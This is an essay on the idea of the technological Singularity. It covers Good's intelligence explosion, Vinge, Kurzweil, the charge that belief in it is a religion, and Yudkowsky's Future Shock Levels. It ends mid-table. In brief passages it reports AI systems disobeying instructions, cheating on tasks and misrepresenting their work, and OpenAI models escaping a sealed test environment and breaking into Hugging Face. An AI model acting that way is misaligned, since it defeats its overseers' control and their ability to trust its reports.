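# How the public receives claims about the Singularity, and what insiders and outsiders assume about the future

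## What the Singularity means and who believes in it

The technological Singularity is the idea that machines smarter than people will change the world so much and so fast that nobody can foresee life afterwards. The name comes from mathematics. The science writer Adam Becker explains in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of the book *More Everything Forever*, that a mathematical singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, applied the word to history. Von Neumann thought technology was speeding up so much that it seemed to be heading for a point past which human affairs could not go on as before.

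The word has since taken on several meanings, and people who argue about the Singularity often mean different things by it. The statistician I. J. Good made a claim about machines that design machines, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge about the limits of prediction, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil about the pace of progress. Some authors use the word just to mean very fast technological growth.

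### Good's intelligence explosion

Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the statement that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument for why it would matter so much takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
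2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is a better designer than any person.
3. People designed the first such machine. A better designer could presumably improve on their work, which means building something better than itself. (Good left readers to fill in this step.)
4. The successor is a better designer again, so the process repeats, and human intelligence falls far behind.

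Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations tend to omit that condition, which makes the passage much more optimistic than the one Good wrote. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, leaves it out when he quotes the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), and so does organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*.

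The argument is weakest where it relies on repeated improvement. Each machine may improve on the last by less and less. A gain of 10 points, followed by gains each half the size of the one before, never adds up to more than 20. Yudkowsky compared this process to a nuclear pile, in which the reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron releases. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first working pile, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. In a bomb, k might be 2.3. By analogy, AI that works on improving AI could stall, improve steadily and gradually speed up the world economy, or improve explosively.

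There is now a little data on this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a quantity r, the returns to research effort, which plays roughly the same role as k. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if r is below 1, because new ideas get harder to find, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Estimates of r from the history of three AI subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

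Many things could impede the feedback loop, including shortages of computing power or data, tasks that AI cannot do, and training runs that take months however clever the researcher is. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed. The futurist Ramez Naam reads the available data differently. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Both sides want better data, much of which only the AI companies have.

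### Vinge's event horizon

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) adopted Good's argument but drew a different conclusion. He told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Besides AI, he suggested that large computer networks might "wake up", people might join themselves closely to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He argued that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, by any of these routes, is the point at which "our models must be discarded".

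People often illustrate this claim with the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole beyond which nobody outside can see. Vinge thought science fiction writers had been the first to feel this limit, because when they tried to work out carefully what technology would do, they ran into an opaque wall that was getting closer.

Yudkowsky (2007) used a chess analogy to argue that the future would be unforeseeable, not just strange, in an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. To know where Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. Likewise, to know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least that smart.

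The comparison supports only a weaker claim than the strict version, because a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still bet sensibly on who will win. Vinge himself did not keep to the strict version. He went on in the same essay to guess at what might follow, including human extinction, partly by reasoning from how people treat animals.

### Kurzweil's accelerating change

Kurzweil's argument extrapolates from past progress and does not depend on a machine that redesigns itself. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each generation of tools helps to make the next, so the rate of progress doubles about every ten years. On that assumption, the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. One can reproduce the figure by counting each decade at the speed it reaches by its end: ten years at twice the starting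 pace, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times, for a total of 20,460.

The essay also offers a theory of why other people expect so little change. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, and people remember the recent past best, so even sophisticated commentators extend today's pace for ten or a hundred years. If Kurzweil is right, this habit will make most people's forecasts too low.

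For Kurzweil, the Singularity is the nearly vertical part of the growth curve. Growth there stays finite, so it isn't a mathematical singularity, but to people living through it the change looks like a rupture in history. Kurzweil knew of the event-horizon view and rejected it because he thinks people can reason well enough to say meaningful things about life after the Singularity, as he has often done. His best-known dates, which *Machines of Loving Grace* repeats, are 2029 for AI that can do everything a person can and 2045 for the Singularity, when he predicts people will merge with their machines and multiply their intelligence a billionfold.

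### How the claims come apart

Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute showed that the strong versions of these claims about the Singularity conflict, although the modest versions support each other. It used an example much like the question of how powerful machine intelligence will be in 2099. Kurzweil predicts that by the end of the century it will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence. If Vinge's claim holds in its strict form, nobody can make such a prediction, because minds beyond human understanding will have been in control for decades. If Good's explosion happens, Kurzweil's method also fails, because machines will do the designing and progress will run at their speed, so a curve fitted to the work of human engineers will no longer apply.

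A critic can be right about one claim without refuting the others. In *Appendix L*, an online supplement to a book, Michael Bess objects that exponential growth is unsustainable in practice. This is a serious problem for Kurzweil's argument, which depends on that growth continuing for decades. It does little to weaken Good's argument, which requires only a machine that is good enough at designing machines, not a long historical trend. Naam argues directly against Good, but still expects AI progress to be incredibly rapid by the standards of nearly any other technology.

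The economist Noah Smith goes further in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. He points out that in about three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems no human mathematician had solved, and that nobody counts this as an explosion. Progress at the current rate would make AI look like a god within the lifetimes of people now alive. Taking Naam's essay as a refutation of "the Singularity", and relaxing, would be a misreading.

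Yudkowsky complained of another usage, in which people who have encountered none of the arguments take the Singularity to be a religion for geeks. This usage contains no testable claim about technology, but the public has often encountered the idea this way.

### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, which would include Good's ultraintelligent machine. Definitions of AGI vary. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the term for systems that outperform people on most tasks, while Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* also includes systems that match them, and adds that superintelligence has no agreed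 technical threshold. Two people can therefore agree about what a system can do but disagree about whether it is AGI.

Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, however it performs on tests. An AI that did nothing except scientific research might be transformative without being general. A general AI might also not be transformative. In Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, engineers could build a machine as able as von Neumann, but it would cost more to run than its work is worth, and life would go on mostly as before. Someone can expect AGI, or even transformative AI, and still think the Singularity is nonsense, since neither term implies that the future is unforeseeable.

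### AI in late 2026

AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks that take seconds. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In November, ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers.

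That same month METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk, published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3 times, and that its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up comes from AI helping with the research. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the current name for Good's loop.) Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's estimate.

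Good's loop is running, but people still direct the work, and no AI has yet developed its own successor without them. The systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done.

### Insiders and outsiders

An insider is someone who builds or studies advanced AI, or who takes part in the communities, many of them online, that discuss its long-run effects. An outsider is anyone else, including well-informed people such as investors, journalists and scholars in other fields. Insiders are more likely to believe in the Singularity. Smith, introducing Naam's essay, says the belief that AI will suddenly take off by improving itself is widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people who work on AI safety.

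They disagree with one another, though. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies. One company researcher defended the word "singularity", despite the mockery it attracts, and used it in Vinge's sense: "I view it as an event horizon." Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal networks and recommendations, so the sample probably leans towards people already interested in the subject.

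People's employers are a poor guide to their opinions. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper with academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the paper treats an intelligence explosion as possible and unproven. Clark has gone further in his own writing, saying that full automation of AI research would take humanity into a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future", a line that appears in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. People who argue about AI online have also long disagreed. Yudkowsky has defended the idea of an explosion for years, and he attributes the rival view, that growth speeds up gradually across the whole economy, to the economist Robin Hanson.

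Some outsiders expect more than many insiders do. In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter about education, argued that one week of AI results in November might be what the beginning of the Singularity looks like. The distinction between insiders and outsiders is still useful, because the two groups' average expectations may differ a lot even if some individuals are exceptions.

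There is an expectation gap if outsiders expect less change from AI than insiders do, or expect it later. There is a valuation gap if outsiders judge the effects to be worse. Either gap can exist without the other, because someone can expect enormous change and dread it, or expect very little and be pleased with it.

Many insiders expect technology to become almost unrecognisable while property, money and the state carry on much as they are. This continuity assumption is often unstated. Someone who expects superintelligence within ten years, and is buying shares now to live on afterwards, assumes that companies will still exist, that courts will still enforce shareholders' claims on them, and that money will still buy what people need. The remaining question is whether insiders are justified in assuming this.

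## Kurzweil's Singularity and the comparison with religion

For many years the public knew the Singularity mainly as Ray Kurzweil's idea. He predicted a date for it and promised eternal life, and critics attacked that promise harder than they attacked his forecast of intelligent machines. Many called the whole idea a religion, and people now make the same comparison about AGI and superintelligence.

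### A warning and a bestseller

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, brought Kurzweil's ideas to a large readership five years before Kurzweil's best-known book came out. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a cover story for the technology magazine Wired, describes a chance meeting with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil, an inventor he respected, told him that they were close and gave him part of an unpublished book in which Kurzweil foresaw near-immortality.

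Joy believed the forecast, and it frightened him. He calculated that by 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for what Kurzweil described. Self-replication worried him most. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a robot or an engineered organism that copies itself can get out of control, and a small group could make one without rare materials.

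Kurzweil's book also quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski argued that people might come to depend on machines so heavily that they could not turn them off, and that otherwise a tiny elite would control the machines and no longer need anyone else's work. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. He took his worries to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, who replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

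Joy and Kurzweil expected nearly the same future but valued it differently, whereas most later critics disputed the forecast itself. Joy's essay reached people outside the industry. Six months after it appeared, Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, told readers of a local newspaper about the "controversial cover story".

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* followed in 2005 and became a bestseller. According to The New York Review of Books, he argued in it that a sudden acceleration in knowledge would soon make immortality feasible. He planned to survive until machines could keep him alive, and he took up to 200 pills and supplements a day. He also hoped to bring back his father, who had died of heart disease in his fifties. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes his plan for an AI to do this by combining 50 boxes of his father's papers with DNA from the grave and the memories of people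 who knew him.

### "The Rapture for nerds"

Many evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture, Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction attributes the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" to a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes the phrase as clearly dismissive and ironic. In MacLeod's plot, however, the nerds turn out to have been right, because they get their Rapture and are still conscious afterwards.

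Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, credited MacLeod with the phrase in remarks that Canavan (2008) reposted. Stross complained that many writers had misunderstood Vinge and were using the Singularity as "magic pixie dust" that could do anything. He and Cory Doctorow later made the phrase the title of a novel. By then the phrase had moved from fiction into journalism, often as "the rapture of the geeks".

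### What scientists objected to

IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for electrical engineers, published a special report on the Singularity in June 2008. According to the press release in Nanowerk (2008), the editors mostly chose contributors who had neither embraced nor rejected the idea. Glenn Zorpette, however, criticized believers in his introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*. He argued that they predict great advances within a conveniently short time because they want to escape death, and a computer that becomes conscious in 400 years would be of no use to them. He gave "Because we all know it's wrong" as his answer to why a mere journalist should doubt that some people now alive will live indefinitely.

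This is a poor reason, as an experience of Adam Becker's shows, even though he too is a critic of Kurzweil. Early in 2020, when the United States had only a handful of Covid cases, he saw a projection of hundreds of thousands by the end of March. It seemed so unlikely that he looked for a mistake, but he could not find one. Within weeks he knew that the projection had been realistic.

Zorpette also had better reasons, including what he saw as Kurzweil's weak grasp of neuroscience. His contributors accepted more of the idea than the mocking title suggests. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were all confident that consciousness would arise in a machine, but they doubted that anyone now alive could upload a mind in time to avoid dying. The philosopher Nordmann (2008) was harsher in *Singular Simplicity*. The headline called the story of the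 Singularity simple and wrong, and he challenged the whole idea of following exponential growth to its logical conclusion.

The Daily Omnivore's *Rapture of the Nerds* (2012) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity. Pinker pointed out that being able to picture a future is not evidence for it, and that the domed cities and jet-packs imagined when he was a child never arrived. Kurzweil, however, also relied on graphs of past progress, so a critic has to show what is wrong with the graphs.

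In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Becker points out that Kurzweil's list of great inventions gets denser towards the present, but people also remember recent history in more detail. The list also omits gunpowder, Newton's physics and the railway, none of which fit his curve. Becker also examines Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That number rose about two-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, but the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteen-fold. By that measure, returns on research diminished even as chips improved at a steady exponential rate.

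Extrapolation can also go absurdly wrong. In 1960 researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to two thousand years of population growth and jokingly predicted that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Growth began to slow within a few years, and about eight billion people are alive today.

Kurzweil agrees that each technology eventually levels off, but replies that a new one then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so the overall trend continues. Becker answers that nothing guarantees the next technology will arrive on schedule. This is a good objection to Kurzweil's confidence in his dates, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

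Other objections concerned Kurzweil's expectation that engineers would reach human-level AI by scanning the brain and copying how it works. Philosophy Now's *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil* raised the physicist Roger Penrose's suggestion that the brain may not run on algorithms at all. The biologist Dennis Bray argued at a Singularity conference in 2010 that the parts of a living cell can be in vastly more states than the parts of a circuit. Kurzweil also claimed that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, but according to Becker it was not appreciably better in 2024 than in 2000.

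The critics were right about the scans, but this mattered less than they thought, because the systems that now write most of the code at AI companies did not come from copying a brain. Yudkowsky had not expected neuroscience to supply the algorithms for the first strong AI, any more than he would expect the first aeroplanes to look like birds. Uploading a mind, however, does require detailed knowledge of the brain, and that part of Kurzweil's forecast still looks far off.

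### Vinge's forecast of the reception

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge had predicted how belief in the Singularity would spread. He wrote that critics of machine intelligence would "have good press" for a while yet, because it is probably foolish to expect human-level machines before computer hardware is as powerful as a brain. After that, he expected signs of the Singularity as machines took over increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas caught on faster. When he began writing, a new idea took decades to enter the culture, but by 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months. He expected the idea of the Singularity to become commonplace as the event approached, although the event itself might still surprise everyone, perhaps even the researchers who caused it.

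Vinge was much too optimistic about how quickly the idea of the Singularity would spread. He introduced it to readers of his fiction in 1986, and it took 25 years to reach the cover of Time, which announced "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". In the cover story, Lev Grossman (Time, 2011) warned readers of an "intellectual gag reflex" and urged them to suppress it, because he considered the Singularity a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth.

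Other outlets took the Time cover as a sign that the Singularity had become a mainstream idea. Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* called it the most mainstream endorsement so far, and Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* joked that anything on the cover of Time must be mainstream. Among insiders, Foresight Institute's *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil, AI and nanotechnology* welcomed the "generally favorable coverage".

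Vinge was half right about the critics. They got good press, but so did believers. As early as 2008, Zorpette was complaining about a steady stream of credulous articles in the science press. Faster hardware does not seem to have settled the debate. The fastest supercomputers now perform about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, well above Kurzweil's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> for the functions of a human brain (other estimates are far higher), and sceptics still find publishers easily.

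Vinge's prediction that the idea would become commonplace has done better. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and opinion polls that year showed alarm about AI among people who had probably never read Vinge. This prediction could come true even if his forecast about machines failed.

### The case for calling it a religion

The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008) quotes the science journalist John Horgan, who contributed to the IEEE Spectrum report, calling the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision." He found a yearning for transcendence understandable in a world with so many serious problems.

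The comparison depends on three resemblances. Believers in the Singularity, like believers in the Rapture, expect a break in history, probably soon, after which the old rules no longer apply. Those who live to see it may escape death, and in Kurzweil's version some of the dead return. In both cases, a small group sees the break coming while everyone else carries on as usual. Grossman described Singularity believers as a tight-knit subculture that had little interest in conventional wisdom, had no fear of sounding ridiculous, and could not believe that other people were still watching television.

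Believers have sometimes used religious language themselves. Vinge imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods", and Broderick (2012) wondered whether the future would be some secular mixture of Apocalypse and Parousia, the Second Coming of Christ. Vinge had anticipated the comparison with religion in 1986, when he called it an ironic accident of the calendar that religious excitement about the year 2000 coincided with what he considered objective evidence.

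Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writers about the end of the world. Both groups divide reality into a bad part and a good part and feel out of place in the world as it is. Both look forward to a new world in which people will have purified bodies, which the ancient writers imagined as heavenly and Moravec and Kurzweil imagine as machines or software. Geraci's comparison helps explain where the ideas come from and why they appeal to people, but it doesn't show whether a machine can design a better machine.

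The computer scientist Nick Szabo also considered the Singularity basically religious, and he added technical arguments against it. He accepted that computers help to improve computers, as they have since the first compilers. But he expected every growth curve to flatten as it approaches physical limits, and he thought specialised machines would always beat a general one in the marketplace. The limits are real, though they may be very far off. The argument about specialisation now looks weak, since companies sell general-purpose models that write software, do mathematics and answer medical questions.

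*How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), an article in MIT Technology Review, shifts the comparison from the Singularity to AGI. It likens belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory, with its magical thinking and search for hidden truths. It also argues that the myth of AGI benefits powerful technology companies and draws funds and talent away from more tangible problems.

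Conspiracy theories tend to survive any evidence against them, and some of Kurzweil's forecasts look a little like this. In 2009 he said that technology could restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024. This did not happen, but he remained just as confident. According to Nautilus, he now puts the Singularity "some time in the 2040s" instead of in 2045. But he also said that AI would match people at everything by 2029, which anyone will be able to check in three years. Vinge even described what he would expect to see if he was wrong, which conspiracy theorists seldom do. He said that hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

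### What the resemblance can prove

Thelot argues in *The AI Apocalypse* that because the AI apocalypse resembles earlier ones, the warnings should matter less to policymakers and are more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties. Many critics only hint at this conclusion. The argument also assumes that whatever made the earlier prophecies false applies to this one. Unlike the earlier prophets, AI researchers have a mechanism that people can examine, and people can measure whether it is speeding up.

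The idea of a break in history is not exclusively religious either. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi suggested that the Singularity has already happened and that we call it the industrial revolution. It brought unpredictable exponential growth and a disorienting change in how people lived, and it was over by 1918. If so, forecasters who expect another such break have a historical precedent.

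In the interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan called the Singularity an escapist fantasy and asked Yudkowsky why that was wrong. Yudkowsky gave the insiders' reply: "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people." He argued that whether an AI working to improve itself takes off or fizzles depends on facts about algorithms, and that some people will be escapists either way. He compared Horgan's reasoning to deciding that there are no goblins in the closet because only foolish people believe in them, instead of opening the closet to look.

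Bayes's rule updates the odds on a claim by multiplying them by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Someone might put the odds of a Singularity at 1 to 4. If the longing for transcendence would produce a movement like Kurzweil's with 90% probability whether or not a Singularity is coming, that movement's existence leaves the odds at 1 to 4, because 0.9 divided by 0.9 is 1.

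This also shows that the comparison with religion can remove a reason to believe in the Singularity without giving a reason to disbelieve in it. Suppose the same person had been impressed by how many clever people believe in it, and had thought such a following three times as likely if the idea was true as if it was false. That would have raised the odds to 3 to 4. On learning that the following would probably exist whether or not the idea was true, the person should go back to 1 to 4.

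Both Kurzweil and his sceptics have motives for their views. Kurzweil will turn 97 in 2045, and he co-founded a company that sells longevity supplements, as Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* mentions, so an outsider has good reason not to take his word for the date. Kurzweil told Grossman that audiences resist life extension even more than his growth curves, and he thought this was because they had put so much effort into coming to terms with death.

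The comparison also fits some insiders badly. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he did not expect a good outcome by default and had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had acquired too many incompatible meanings. He later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Anyone who accepts the book's argument has no reason to expect to be saved while others die.

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Newport nevertheless finds an "article of faith" in talk of superintelligence. He thinks ChatGPT made anything seem possible, so people who had spent years asking what would happen if superintelligence arrived began asking what would happen when it did. His better argument is about the burden of proof. He argues that anyone who lectures on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus should first show that cloning one is feasible, and he thinks Yudkowsky skipped the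 equivalent step for superintelligence.

An AI safety researcher replied in the comments, although he too doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence. He argued that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and the sceptics among them expected it to take fifteen years instead of five, people should certainly be discussing fences. Newport had also made a checkable claim, that the best coding models struggled to produce much more than basic demonstrations, which is now plainly out of date.

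### A sceptical case from 2026

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, base their argument on how the technology works, not on the psychology of believers. They wrote after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They define the Singularity as the point where machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, and say today's systems do neither.

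Their first objection is that a model cannot learn while it runs. Training fixes its internal settings, and the model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. AI can help with parts of the work of making a better model, but people still have to start another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of chips.

This counts against Altman's claim more than Good's. Good's machine only has to design a better successor, which a model with fixed settings could do without rewriting itself while it runs. For now people still direct the process, so Altman's claim was premature on Riemer and Peter's definition. But AI does a growing share of the work, and the objection will weaken if that continues.

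They also deny that the intelligence of people and machines can be ranked on a single scale. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so in their view it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. This is a reasonable objection to vague claims that machines will "surpass" us. The feedback loop, however, depends only on skill at AI research, and a machine might be better at that than any person while still failing at tasks a child can do.

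Riemer and Peter argue more convincingly about responsibility. People who describe the break-in as an awakening, or as an agent "going rogue", make the technology sound grander than it is and excuse the company that failed to contain it. Their complaint holds even if the Singularity is coming, because OpenAI would still have been responsible for the sandbox.

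## Yudkowsky's 1999 scale of future shock

Critics of the Singularity often attributed belief in it to the psychology of the believers. Eliezer Yudkowsky instead used psychology to explain why other people recoil from the idea. His Future Shock Levels, published online in 1999, rank people by how radical a future they can think about calmly.

Yudkowsky took the term from the writer Alvin Toffler, whose bestseller *Future Shock* appeared in 1970. Toffler described future shock as the sense of "too much change in too short a period of time", and he expected it to overwhelm people as industrial society turned into something new. Gioia, in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, quotes Toffler calling it a "real sickness", but thinks the exact opposite of his prediction came true.

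Toffler wrote about future shock in people who live through rapid change, and Yudkowsky applied the term to people who only hear about it. Hughes (2011) reports in *How shocked will you be by the future?* that Yudkowsky had talked with many kinds of futurists and noticed that some ideas were too far out for one group but not for another.

### The five levels

| Level | What people at this level can take calmly | Who is typically there |
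|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Technology already in everyday use | Most people, including journalists and politicians |
| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred, the frontier of current technology | Scientists, programmers, early adopters |
| SL2 | Medical immortality, travel to other planets, major genetic engineering | Science fiction fans |
| SL3 | Nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), human-level AI, mind uploading | Transhumanists, who want technology to take people beyond their biological limits |
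| SL4 | The Singularity, minds far beyond the human, the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians, who work to bring the Singularity about |

A person's level on the scale depends on which ideas no longer shock them, not on which ideas they have heard of or find thrilling. In October 2000, a member of a transhumanist mailing list suggested that New Agers must score high. Yudkowsky replied, in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, that they were around SL −3, "since they can still be impressed by pyramids". He admitted in the same message that almost everyone was already using the scale to describe what fascinated people, and that he should probably revise it to match.

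### How far up a listener can go

The scale had a practical purpose. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out how to build a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He needed programmers and rich donors, and he wanted to avoid a public backlash. He guessed that an article needed at least a thousand readers to produce one useful recruit, and that an audience already at SL2 or SL3 would yield about ten times as many.

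Yudkowsky generally advised writers to avoid jumps of more than two levels where possible, and to reserve concrete pictures of SL4 for readers at SL2 and above. He was stricter on his original page, where he wrote that it was hard to introduce people to ideas more than one level above their own. Someone who still worried about virtual reality could safely hear about medical immortality, but nanotechnology would frighten them even if they believed in it.

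Yudkowsky thought future shock strengthened every reaction, good or bad, so an article with too much of it would create enemies as well as converts. He gave no survey or experiment to support the rule. He also saw that it would be hard to follow with the general public, because there is little to say about the Singularity below SL3. A campaign aimed at everyone might have to jump three levels anyway.

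To explain the claim that minds smarter than ours could help put the world right, a writer could tell a transhumanist at SL3 everything Yudkowsky then believed: an AI would redesign itself repeatedly until it became a "Power", able to rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule. This would be a jump of one level. For a programmer at SL1 it would be a jump of three, so he advised mentioning AI and how hard it is to foresee what a greater intelligence would do, but leaving out the Powers and the feedback loop that produces them. From that, the programmer would probably imagine something like a team of brilliant and kindly scientists.

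Yudkowsky considered this honest on certain conditions. The writer must not describe the kindly scientists, because the writer does not believe in them. The reasoning and the emotional appeal must also still work once the reader learns the rest. He called this test "invariance under the whole story". He knew that many journalists would call a partial account a form of lying, but he argued that the web had changed things because anyone interested could follow a link to the full version.

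That answer doesn't help readers who never follow the link. He also maintained that the mild and strong versions had the same benefits and risks, which is hard to accept. Many people would welcome new scientific advisers but object to dismantling the solar system, and they would want to know which they were being asked to support.

The Foresight Institute, a group that promotes nanotechnology, passed the scale on to its readers in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*. It asked them which level they could face with "calm acceptance" and offered as a quick check that the levels below their own should seem boring and the levels above it flaky. It called the scale a key tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate design of ideas to spread. The institute said it was not endorsing any level as correct. But it also advised that careful wording could move people up the scale, and that SL4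 ideas could be reworded to be friendlier to newcomers, which suggests it saw higher levels as better.

### Comfort and belief

Being comfortable with an idea is different from believing it. Bill Joy believed Kurzweil's forecast and was frightened by it. A former Singularitarian who commented on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, could happily discuss the wildest scenario without expecting it to happen.

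Being comfortable with an idea or believing it does not make it true, as Yudkowsky's own history illustrates. In 1999 he was as comfortable with superintelligence as anyone. He thought nanotechnology was most likely to wipe out humanity, and that the way to survive was to build a superhuman AI before nanotechnology arrived. He later concluded that building one would probably kill everyone, though his place on the scale had not changed.

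*The Plan to Singularity* describes what Yudkowsky called his nightmare scenario. The AI is almost ready to run, but the board of the institute that built it consists of funders who liked the idea of the Singularity and never adjusted to it emotionally. They lose their nerve and start to meddle with the design. In 1999 he saw this as immaturity. Anyone who accepts his later arguments would conclude that the nervous board members had the better judgement, and that their discomfort might have saved their lives.

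The scale is at best a partial theory of why outsiders recoil. It fits people who reject an idea before considering it, as Glenn Zorpette seemed to do with radical life extension. It is a poor explanation when someone understands a proposal and dislikes it, and a low score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Who decides which way is up

The scale also places Yudkowsky's own group at the top. Ramez Naam knows the case for an intelligence explosion and rejects it. If the levels measure comfort, he could be at SL4 with those who accept it. But many people assume the levels measure belief, which would place him lower and make his disagreement look like a failure to keep up.

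Some insiders took pride in their position. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky hoped that Singularitarians' personalities would take on some of the future shock of their subject, which they could then use "to shock people at parties". People who enjoy shocking others have a reason to hold shocking opinions that doesn't depend on the evidence.

Peter de Blanc raised a more technical problem in *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, which he reposted on LessWrong. He treated shock levels as beliefs and accepted that careful thought tends to raise them. This conflicts with the rule that a rational person cannot expect their own estimate to go up. If you know that tomorrow's evidence will probably persuade you to expect more, you should expect more today. Rational estimates should therefore move both up and down, whereas shock levels mostly rise.

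De Blanc's explanation was that people picture one future, the likeliest, when they should be spreading their bets over many. He imagined two futurists who consider four technologies over the next hundred years:

| Technology | Ignorant futurist | Knowledgeable futurist |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing | 20% | 70% |
| Faster-than-light travel | 20% | 8% |
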